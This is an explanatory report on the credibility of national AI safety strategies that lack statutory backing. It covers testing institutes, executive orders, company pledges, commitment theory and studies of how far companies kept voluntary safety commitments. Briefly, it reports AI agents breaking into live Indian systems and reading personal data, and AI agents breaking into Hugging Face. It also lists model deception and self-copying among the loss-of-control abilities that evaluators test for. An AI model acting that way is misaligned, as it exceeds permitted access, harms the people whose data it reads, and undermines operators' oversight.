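# Credibility of national AI safety strategies without statutory backing

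## National AI safety strategies and the kinds of backing they can have

A national AI safety strategy is a government's stated plan for managing severe risks from frontier AI, together with the bodies and agreements that carry it out. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Since 2023 several governments, including those of Britain and the United States, have pursued such strategies without a law that obliges developers to cooperate, relying instead on testing institutes, international summits and promises from companies.

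The most advanced AI models change every few months, so legislators who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on how models are trained. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Few companies work at that scale. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of British MPs, noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms based in the United States and China make most of the leading models, which leaves them outside Britain's jurisdiction.

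A strategy can be spread across several documents and statements. Britain's strategy is set out in a 2023 founding paper for its testing institute, statements to Parliament, a cyber security bill and the prime minister's plans for the G20. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking the government to explain how its existing, proposed and new laws would work together on AI.

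Most of these strategies rely on pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four things for evaluators to look for: help a model could give attackers, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, weaknesses in the model's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. At the time, most such tests took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. The paper also said that the institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and both limits still hold.

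The timing of a safety test matters because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. A test in the week after release may still be good science, but it is too late to prevent the release.

### Five kinds of backing

Officials who want to test a model need access from its developer. Their request may be backed by a statute, an executive order, a general power that legislators created for another purpose, an agreement with the company, or the company's public pledge. These kinds of backing differ in whether they allow officials to see a model before release and in how hard they are to undo.

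A statute can turn a government's request to examine a model into a right. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would do this. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency its model before first release, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for capabilities that would assist serious cyber attacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. It could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so even this right would depend on the government having enough staff to use it.

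The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Britain has no equivalent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's framework. Legislation, such as that passed in the European Union, South Korea, Japan and some American states, is comparatively hard to remove because legislators normally have to pass another act in a public vote to repeal it.

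An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It binds officials, but it applies to companies only where it uses a power that Congress has already granted. President Biden's order of October 2023, for example, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report safety test results. President Trump revoked that order with a signature on his first day back in office in January 2025.

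Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 took the milder course. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) says it "asks" companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models. MeriTalk describes the period slightly differently, as running before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. American officials may therefore see a model if its developer agrees. Outsiders have had trouble learning the terms because the White House had not published the testing framework by 10 September, although officials finished it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

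A later order shows the limits of such orders. On 29 September, Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. Only Congress can change the legal definition of AI.

General powers are those that a legislature created for purposes other than AI safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in almost any trade, and in 2026 it opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the commission to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. That is more compulsion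 than anything in the June order. But it applies to companies' past conduct and what they have told consumers, and it doesn't give officials routine access to models before release. The power is durable because it rests on statute, but its use against AI companies is less so because it depends on who runs the agency.

India relies on this kind of backing more openly than most countries, through existing laws and sectoral regulators. In October 2026 its computer emergency response team warned that AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) had reached live Indian systems during research and evaluation and had read business records, including personal data. The Financial Express' *CERT-In alert raises focus on agentic AI guardrails* reports that the affected organisations had failed to detect the intrusions. Tewari writes in *Agentic AI* that the incidents surfaced only because the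 AI developers chose to disclose them. A law requiring victims to report breaches would not have helped here, because the victims did not know about them.

Britain may soon acquire a general power that reaches further. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals with essential services such as energy, health and water. In October the government proposed a new clause that, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to run tests and punish refusal. The clause would reach developers indirectly, because the developer of a model used by an energy company, for example, could count as a critical supplier. Smith is a critic of the clause, and official accounts have been more modest. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI spoke only of considering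 how the bill could address AI risks, and gave near-miss reporting as an example. In early December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* described a bill for essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, without mentioning AI developers. Parliament had not yet passed the bill at that point. Even on Smith's reading, the power seems ill-suited to a new company's first model, because no essential service uses it yet.

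The fourth kind of backing is a contract or memorandum of understanding with the company. A court can enforce a contract, while a memorandum usually records both sides' intentions without creating a legal duty. A government that buys AI services can require testing in the purchase contract, but this gives it control only over its own use of the model, not over the model's release to others. Cooperation agreements are more common. Those that the US testing institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 covered access to major new models before and after release.

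Under such an agreement, the official sees the model for as long as the company wants the arrangement to continue. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body and not a regulator, lists pre-deployment access to leading models among its resources. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government had spent several weeks in talks with the AI companies and the US government "to retain access" for the institute. The need for talks suggests that the government has no legal right to that access. Either side can let a memorandum lapse without a vote, and outsiders may not hear of it.

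A public pledge is the least demanding kind of backing for the party that makes it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, fits on one page. The signatories promised four layers of control: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors to check them again, and an independent board committee to read the audits and enforce repairs. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Baker Botts both summarise these layers. None of the four involves a government official, so the companies could keep every promise without an official seeing a model.

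Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A signatory can announce that it is leaving or quietly do less than it pledged, and it risks only embarrassment. Arnold & Porter notes, however, that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Courts might therefore come to give a pledge some legal weight, although nobody could count on that in advance.

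Governments combine these instruments. A president may order agencies to design a testing scheme, the agencies may sign agreements under it, and a legislature may later make the scheme compulsory. A strategy without a statute can therefore have anything from almost no backing to quite a lot.

### Countries without a binding national law

None of the six countries below has a binding national law aimed at frontier AI developers, though general consumer, privacy and cyber security laws still apply to them. In the United States, individual states have legislated but Congress has not, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that guardrails will be hard to pass even after Democrats take control of Congress in 2027. The last column gives the date to which each legal position is current. For Canada, Australia and Singapore,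 that is the end of 2025, and their governments may have acted since.

| Country | Main document | Safety body | Legal powers over frontier developers | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No single strategy; ministerial statement on AI policy, October 2026 | AI Security Institute (AISI) | None specific to frontier AI; Cyber Security and Resilience Bill not yet passed | December 2026 |
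| United States | Executive order of 2 June 2026; White House Accord, September 2026 | CAISSI, the federal AI testing centre | No federal power to require access before release; general FTC powers; bills pending | December 2026 |
| Canada | Voluntary code of conduct on advanced generative AI, 2023 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None specific; the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 | End of 2025 |
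| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | None specific; the government relies on existing laws | End of 2025 |
| India | India AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute | None specific; existing laws and sectoral regulators | October 2026 |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | None specific; the framework is voluntary | End of 2025 |

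Every country in the table has a safety body, but none has given that body the power to demand a model. Their funding also varies widely. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

### Chronology

- November 2023: Britain founds the AI Safety Institute, which it later renames the AI Security Institute.
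- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary framework for government testing of frontier models.
- July 2026: AI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord.
- 10 November 2026: Gottheimer and Lawler introduce a bill for compulsory testing before release.
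- 18 November 2026: British MPs publish their list of ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.
- Start of December 2026: Downing Street sets out plans for a G20 "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

In October 2026, AISI's scientists were examining Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although British officials had no legal right to examine a frontier model. Without a statute, the next test would depend on the company's consent, even if testing might delay a launch or produce an unwelcome finding. Parliaments, campaigners, developers and foreign governments all have to decide when a strategy based on such arrangements is credible and how much weight to give it.

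## What makes a government's promise believable

A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep when keeping it becomes burdensome. Whether a promise deserves belief depends on what its maker will want to do, and be able to do, when the time comes. Polls can measure whether people believe a promise, but people sometimes believe promises that the maker has no reason to keep and doubt ones that the maker will almost certainly keep. Even a sincere promise can lack credibility, because a minister who promises to stand up to AI developers may have left office by the time a dangerous model appears.

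Most of the theory comes from work on house prices, inflation, royal debt and war. It applies to AI safety because there, too, people have to decide now whether to rely on what a government will do later.

### Binding oneself

The economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that it is easier to make someone believe a claim if it is true, because a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. People who want others to believe a claim about their own future conduct should therefore look for a way to make it true.

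His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can swear that he will go no higher, but the seller knows that he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Because he has given up the option to pay more without a penalty, he can convince the seller that he will walk away by showing him the bet.

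The bet is useless if the seller cannot see it. The seller can also offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, so it binds the buyer only as long as the third party refuses. A government has the same problem when it makes a promise to an ally, or to an industry that would be glad to release it from the promise.

Schelling also explains why being easy to punish can be an advantage. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Lawsuits are a burden, but nobody would lend money to a corporation or sign a contract with it if they couldn't sue it. Similarly, a government that lets courts hold it to a promise loses some freedom but can make promises that others would not otherwise accept.

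Legislation can also make a government's promise believable. When American officials negotiate under limits set by Congress, and Congress will not meet again in time to change them, foreign negotiators can see that the officials have no room to give way. If Congress could reconvene the next morning, the foreign negotiators would have less reason to take the limits seriously.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

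Even a strong and honest government may break a promise. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, and a government can try to achieve this by announcing that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once people have built houses, protecting them makes sense. People foresee this, so they build, and army engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same problem. After somebody has invented a product, the public would gain if everyone could copy it freely, but inventors who expected the government to allow this would have less reason to invent.

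The mathematics fits into two periods. Let S be the welfare of society, π₂ the policy that the government chooses in the later period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the earlier and later periods. X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which people respond to policy. When the later period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so a government that does its best from there chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

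This weighs the policy's direct effect and its effect on what people do next. A government that could fix the whole plan at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by what that behaviour is worth. In the flood plain, it represents the houses that people would never have built. Once they have built them, the term drops out of the calculation, so a government that makes the best decision at every moment can end up with a worse result than one that stuck to a rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households, where there is no conflict of interest.

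A promise to oppose the release of unsafe AI models is similar. Much of its value comes from developers taking more care because they expect the government to act. By the time a finished model fails a test, its developer has spent the money, customers are waiting, and it is too late to influence how carefully the model was trained. Opposing the release may still prevent harm, but the case for doing so looks weaker than it did when the minister made the promise, and developers can foresee this.

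Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to choose simple, easily understood rules, so that any departure by a policymaker is obvious, and to make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. Such a delay would be a poor fit for a frontier AI rule that names a technical threshold, because the threshold could be out of date before the rule took effect. It would do less harm to a procedural rule, such as a duty to publish test results before a release.

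### How lenders came to trust the English Crown, if they did

The standard historical case is the English state's debt. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that a ruler can make a commitment either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting rules that leave him no room to misbehave. They found that rulers had very seldom succeeded by record alone.

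The early Stuart kings broke the terms of their loans. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London at 10 per cent for one year. At the end of the year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then stopped paying interest for several years, lowered the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 without asking the lenders, and repaid the principal only in 1628. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to treat his lenders better. That reason weakens when he is short of money, and it is weakest when he may lose his throne, because he then cares little about next year's loans. North and Weingast therefore see institutions as a complement to reputation, needed when reputation fails.

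After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could veto spending and audit it afterwards, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The Crown also knew that two kings had already been dethroned. From 1694 many of the loans went through the new Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payment too, so a default would have cut off the government's supply of credit. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, and North and Weingast take this as proof that lenders had come to trust the government.

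Later historians have disputed North and Weingast's evidence. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that interest rates on British debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability, and that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries with weaker property rights. It concludes that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) defends the original thesis with a different list of reforms, arguing that the Revolution did change the constitution sharply, though not in the ways North and Weingast identified.

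The dispute over England's high interest rates after 1688 shows why people's reactions are an unreliable test of a promise. The rates might mean that the new institutions did not yet bind the government, or that they did and lenders who remembered the Stuarts took forty years to notice. The rates alone cannot show which explanation is right. Similarly, a government's AI strategy may deserve more or less belief than it gets, and applause at a summit is poor evidence of its credibility.

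North and Weingast's argument suggests that promises are safer when there are more veto points, meaning people or bodies who must agree to a change of policy. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, makes the more basic objection that veto points help on average but are neither necessary nor sufficient. He argues that a single chamber with a creditor majority can protect lenders, while several chambers full of landowners may not. Most members of Parliament after 1688 were landowners, who could have cut their own taxes by defaulting on the debt. Lenders were safe largely because they belonged to a wider Whig coalition that voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. The safety of a promise therefore depends on who holds the vetoes and what they want, as well as how many vetoes there are.

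### Sunk costs and tied hands

A government can also try to show others what it wants by sending a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by ensuring that they will face a penalty later if they do not follow through. Fearon calls this penalty an audience cost because a domestic political audience imposes it on leaders who back down.

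In AI policy, founding a testing institute mostly sinks costs, whereas a prime minister ties her hands if she says on television which test result would make her oppose a release. The difference matters when that result arrives. The money spent on the institute is gone whether she acts or not, so it gives her no new reason to act. The spending is still evidence to outsiders that the government cares about AI risk, since otherwise it would probably have spent the money elsewhere. Her televised statement makes it politically harder to back down, provided that voters remember it and mind. If few people follow model releases, she may face no penalty for backing down.

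Many measures both cost a government money and make it easier to act on its promise later. Slantchev (2005) observed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money and also raises the chance of winning a war. When he modelled both effects together, he found that leaders could sometimes bluff successfully, which models with only one kind of cost had ruled out. An AI testing institute similarly costs money, and its staff make it easier to act on a dangerous model later. But a government could also fund one to look serious, with no intention of acting on its findings.

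Signals that cost the sender little are generally weak. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's two, those the sender pays in instalments and those the sender can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs are reported to have done so when the costs were low.

### Four tests for a promise

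These arguments lead to four tests, and a promise that fails just one of them can be worth very little. Content is whether the government has specified who will do what, and by when. Capacity is whether it has the money, staff and access to deliver. Constraint is whether it would lose much by breaking the promise. Checkability is whether outsiders can see if it has kept the promise.

A promise needs specific content so that people can tell whether it has been kept. Schelling warned that a threat loses force if nobody has defined its trigger objectively, because when the moment comes, both the party that made the threat and the party that received it will prefer to decide that nothing has triggered it. A government and a developer looking at a borderline test result would be in the same position. Suppose that a law obliges a well-staffed institute to respond "appropriately" to dangerous models,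 requires the minister to resign if it fails to, and opens all its files to the public. Even though everyone could see what the institute did, nobody could say whether it had broken the promise, because the law doesn't define an appropriate response.

A government's promise is believable only if the government has the capacity to keep it. In 1617 the English Crown took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. A king with those accounts would have had trouble repaying his lenders however tightly a constitution bound him, and part of the settlement after 1688 was that Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue. Similarly, a government might promise to test every frontier model itself and publish the results on a public website within 30 days of receiving the model, with a minister's job at stake. If it employs only three evaluators, it will miss the deadline even with the minister's job at stake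 and the results public.

**Constraint.** Suppose the same government had two hundred evaluators but faced no penalty from voters, courts or allies for ending the scheme, which it could do by deleting a web page. Its promise would be precise, feasible and easy to check, but the government would keep it only until it became inconvenient. President Biden's order on AI, which his successor revoked, came close to this case.

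A government's promise is more believable when others can check whether it was kept. Schelling gives an example from the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 the agency in charge declared that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The plan was not believable because the agency had not settled what each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had raised or cut an allotment. A government might likewise promise to warn a developer privately whenever a model fails a named test. It has the evaluators and the model it needs to run the test, and the responsible official would be dismissed if the public learned of a missed warning, but the public would not learn of one because the results and the warnings are both secret.

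When a promise is about something that can't be observed, Schelling advises attaching it to something that can, even if that is not the real object. For example, companies pay salesmen a commission because they cannot measure effort. Similarly, outsiders cannot measure how seriously a government takes AI safety, but they can see whether it published a report on the promised date. However, officials may come to care more about meeting the date than about the report.

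A strategy is hollow when its stated aims depend on actions that nobody is able or obliged to take. Under the tests, it lacks capacity or constraint where these matter most to its aims. Good drafting and full publicity would not fix this, though they would help outsiders notice it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a government promises to publicly oppose the release of any model its evaluators judge unsafe, and such a model then arrives. Opposing the release brings a benefit B of 6, from harm avoided and credit earned, and a loss C of 10, from lost investment and a quarrel with the developer and perhaps its home country. If the government stays silent, outsiders notice with probability p, in which case it suffers a penalty A.

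Opposing the release is therefore worth B − C, or −4, and backing down is worth −pA on average. The government keeps its promise if opposing is the less painful choice, which means that

B + pA > C.

| Case | A | p | B + pA | C | Is the promise credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty, certain discovery | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 | No |
| Large penalty, even chance of discovery | 6 | 0.5 | 9 | 10 | No |
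| Large penalty, certain discovery | 6 | 1 | 12 | 10 | Yes |

A government has more reason to keep a promise when the penalty for breaking it is larger and discovery is more likely. A statute can raise the penalty, because ministers who ignore a legal duty may have to answer to a court as well as to the newspapers. Publishing test results makes discovery more likely. Suppose a government will keep its promise only if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery, exceeds 4. With a penalty of 2 and an even chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 1. A statute that raised the penalty to 6 would bring the expected penalty to 3, while publication alone would bring it to 2 even if discovery became certain, so this government needs both. If the statute raised the penalty above 8, it would be enough without further publication.

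In the formula, A represents constraint and p represents checkability. The formula applies only when content and capacity are already in place. If "unsafe" has no agreed meaning, outsiders cannot recognise a retreat, and if the evaluators never receive the model, the government never has to choose whether to keep its promise. The formula omits money already spent on the evaluators because the government cannot recover it whether or not it keeps the promise, although outsiders may treat that spending as a sign that B is high.

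A government a month from an election may give only half weight to a penalty that would arrive after the vote. The successful case then falls from 12 to 9 and the promise fails, much as the Stuarts' promises did when they were desperate for cash. The promise also fails if C rises above 12, which could easily happen if the developer is a large investor or its model is already in wide demand.

The calculation covers only whether the government will speak up. A separate model would have to cover whether the developer then gives way, which depends on what the developer fears.

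### Does credibility require a statute?

The argument that a strategy without a statute cannot be credible rests on two assumptions. The first is that a government keeps a burdensome promise only if breaking it would be worse for the government than keeping it. The second is that only a statute can make breaking it worse.

A promise needs a penalty behind it only when the cost of keeping it, C, is larger than the benefit, B. Governments also promise things they will want to do anyway. If opposing an unsafe model brought a benefit of 12, the government in the example would do it without a penalty. A promise to fund research that ministers themselves find useful may be of this kind, and the absence of a statute is weak evidence of whether they will keep it.

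Statutes usually make a promise harder to break, but a legislature that can pass a law can also repeal it. Stasavage's account of the veto points suggests that the protection depends on who would have to agree to the repeal. In the United States, repeal normally needs both chambers of Congress and the president. In Britain, a government with a firm majority in the House of Commons can generally repeal an act, since the House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them permanently. The same statute would therefore constrain an American government more than a British one, though it would also be harder to enact. Even an easy repeal happens in public, which pushes p close to 1. These protections don't help if the statute itself is weak, for instance because it sets duties without providing the staff to enforce them.

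The claim that only a statute can bind a government is the weakest of the four. Reputation also binds a government whenever it expects to deal with the same people again and they can see what it does. Schelling shows how to strengthen this effect by dividing a large promise into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat, but if they take turns giving small sums, neither ever risks more than one instalment. A government could build trust this way by publishing a series of test reports on schedule. However, such a record cannot show how the government would behave when the stakes are much higher. North and Weingast note that medieval kings generally honoured their debts, but that several repudiated them when a second, more plentiful source of funds appeared.

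A promise is also more believable if the government would lose money by breaking it. An annual budget for a testing institute does not have this effect, because ministers can cut it the next year and keep the savings. A long contract with heavy cancellation charges, covering staff and computers, would come closer. It would keep the evaluators in their jobs, but ministers could still ignore their findings.

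Delegation takes the decision away from the person who would be tempted to break the promise. Schelling's example is the car insurer, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures because it has a reputation to protect in the next accident. An AI institute whose scientists decided when to publish would similarly take that choice away from ministers. But Stasavage points out that a ruler who faces no other veto can easily revoke delegated powers, and that delegation may even weaken credibility by giving him an easy way to default that no court can challenge. Ministers could likewise revoke the powers of an institute they had created by announcement. A statute would make the institute harder for ministers to silence, even if it gave the institute no power over developers.

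The argument still holds, but only for promises that a government loses far more than it gains by keeping. If the government in the example lost 20 instead of 10 by opposing a release, the penalty for backing down would have to exceed 14, even if every test result were public. A court or the loss of a parliamentary majority might penalize the government that heavily, but a week of embarrassing press coverage probably would not.

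## Companies' safety pledges to governments

When a government manages AI risk through company pledges, its strategy works only if developers keep those pledges once doing so becomes expensive. This is true even if ministers are sincere and their testing institute has excellent staff.

A company's public pledge can work even if no court can enforce it, because outsiders can compare what the company does with what it promised. If they find that it has fallen short, customers, employees and investors may think less of the company, and officials may start to favour regulation. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to keep the pledge.

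Each of these steps can fail. Outsiders can't hold a company to a promise too vague to break, and they can't judge conduct they never see. Even when they find a broken promise, they may not react strongly enough to matter. A bank that has built its software around one developer's model is unlikely to replace it just because the developer published a safety document late. Officials who hope the developer will invest in their country, or who need its permission to test its next model, have reasons to overlook a lapse.

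A false public promise may also lead to legal action in the United States. The FTC has acted against companies for unsubstantiated claims about their AI products without needing an AI law, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). A company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor might face a similar case, but one that promised to "advance" safety research probably would not, because nobody could prove the statement false. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, which makes pledges harder to check.

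### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which announced Apple's signature, describes the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

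The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

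The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so that the commitments would also apply to new models from companies well behind the leaders. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, but the White House never created a procedure for monitoring them or a penalty for ignoring them.

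### What the signatories could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them. They accepted only information that the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

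The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for advanced AI developers, took the top six places.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. If the other fourteen shared nothing, the pledge gave officials no early warning about their models.

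A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish information about what they were doing. A company might guard its model weights carefully but keep its methods secret, because a description could help a thief. It might also have given officials information that it was not free to disclose. The 11 zeros therefore show only that outsiders could not tell whether those companies had poor security.

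A point on the scale is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because it relies on the company's own account. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents them from detecting child sexual exploitation. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, partly reflects companies that had nothing to label because they made no audio or image models. The average was 84% among the eight companies that did make such models.

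The wording of the commitments made scoring difficult. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 cases, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main cause. For example, the companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" without specifying how much money or authority a team needed. White House officials would have had the same difficulty if they had tried to judge whether a company had kept its word.

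All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. None earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology's nature and limits. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. These results are roughly what one would expect if companies mainly kept the promises they had other reasons to keep. But the study has no measurements from before the pledge, so it cannot show whether signing changed what any company did.

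### The chemical industry's experience

A study of an older pledge, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, could make that comparison. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which set out principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Companies had to sign up to belong to the association, but it did not punish members that fell short.

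King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic chemicals that plants release, and compared each plant's emissions with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

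The result suggests that a signature on a pledge is poor evidence of improvement. It does not prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, because the companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. King and Lenox could do the study only because a 1986 act of Congress required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Wang and colleagues had no such mandatory reports for AI and had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

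### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, companies made a more demanding pledge at an international AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen signed at the time and four have joined since. The pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework specifies which abilities would make a model too dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them.

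The signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). This comes close to the objective trigger that Schelling recommended for threats. However, each company sets its own thresholds and may let its approach "evolve" as long as it explains why in public. A company can therefore loosen its framework and still claim to have kept the promise.

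The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed the deadline for at least one part of their pledge.

By December 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six others had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. This is the latest full count. Zhang and colleagues also count eight companies that had not honoured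 the commitment.

The deadline probably helped, since companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But lawmakers in Europe and California were asking for similar documents by then, so the deadline may not have been the only reason. Company frameworks also informed the rules that the European Union, California and New York adopted, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a non-binding pledge can still be useful as a draft for legislation.

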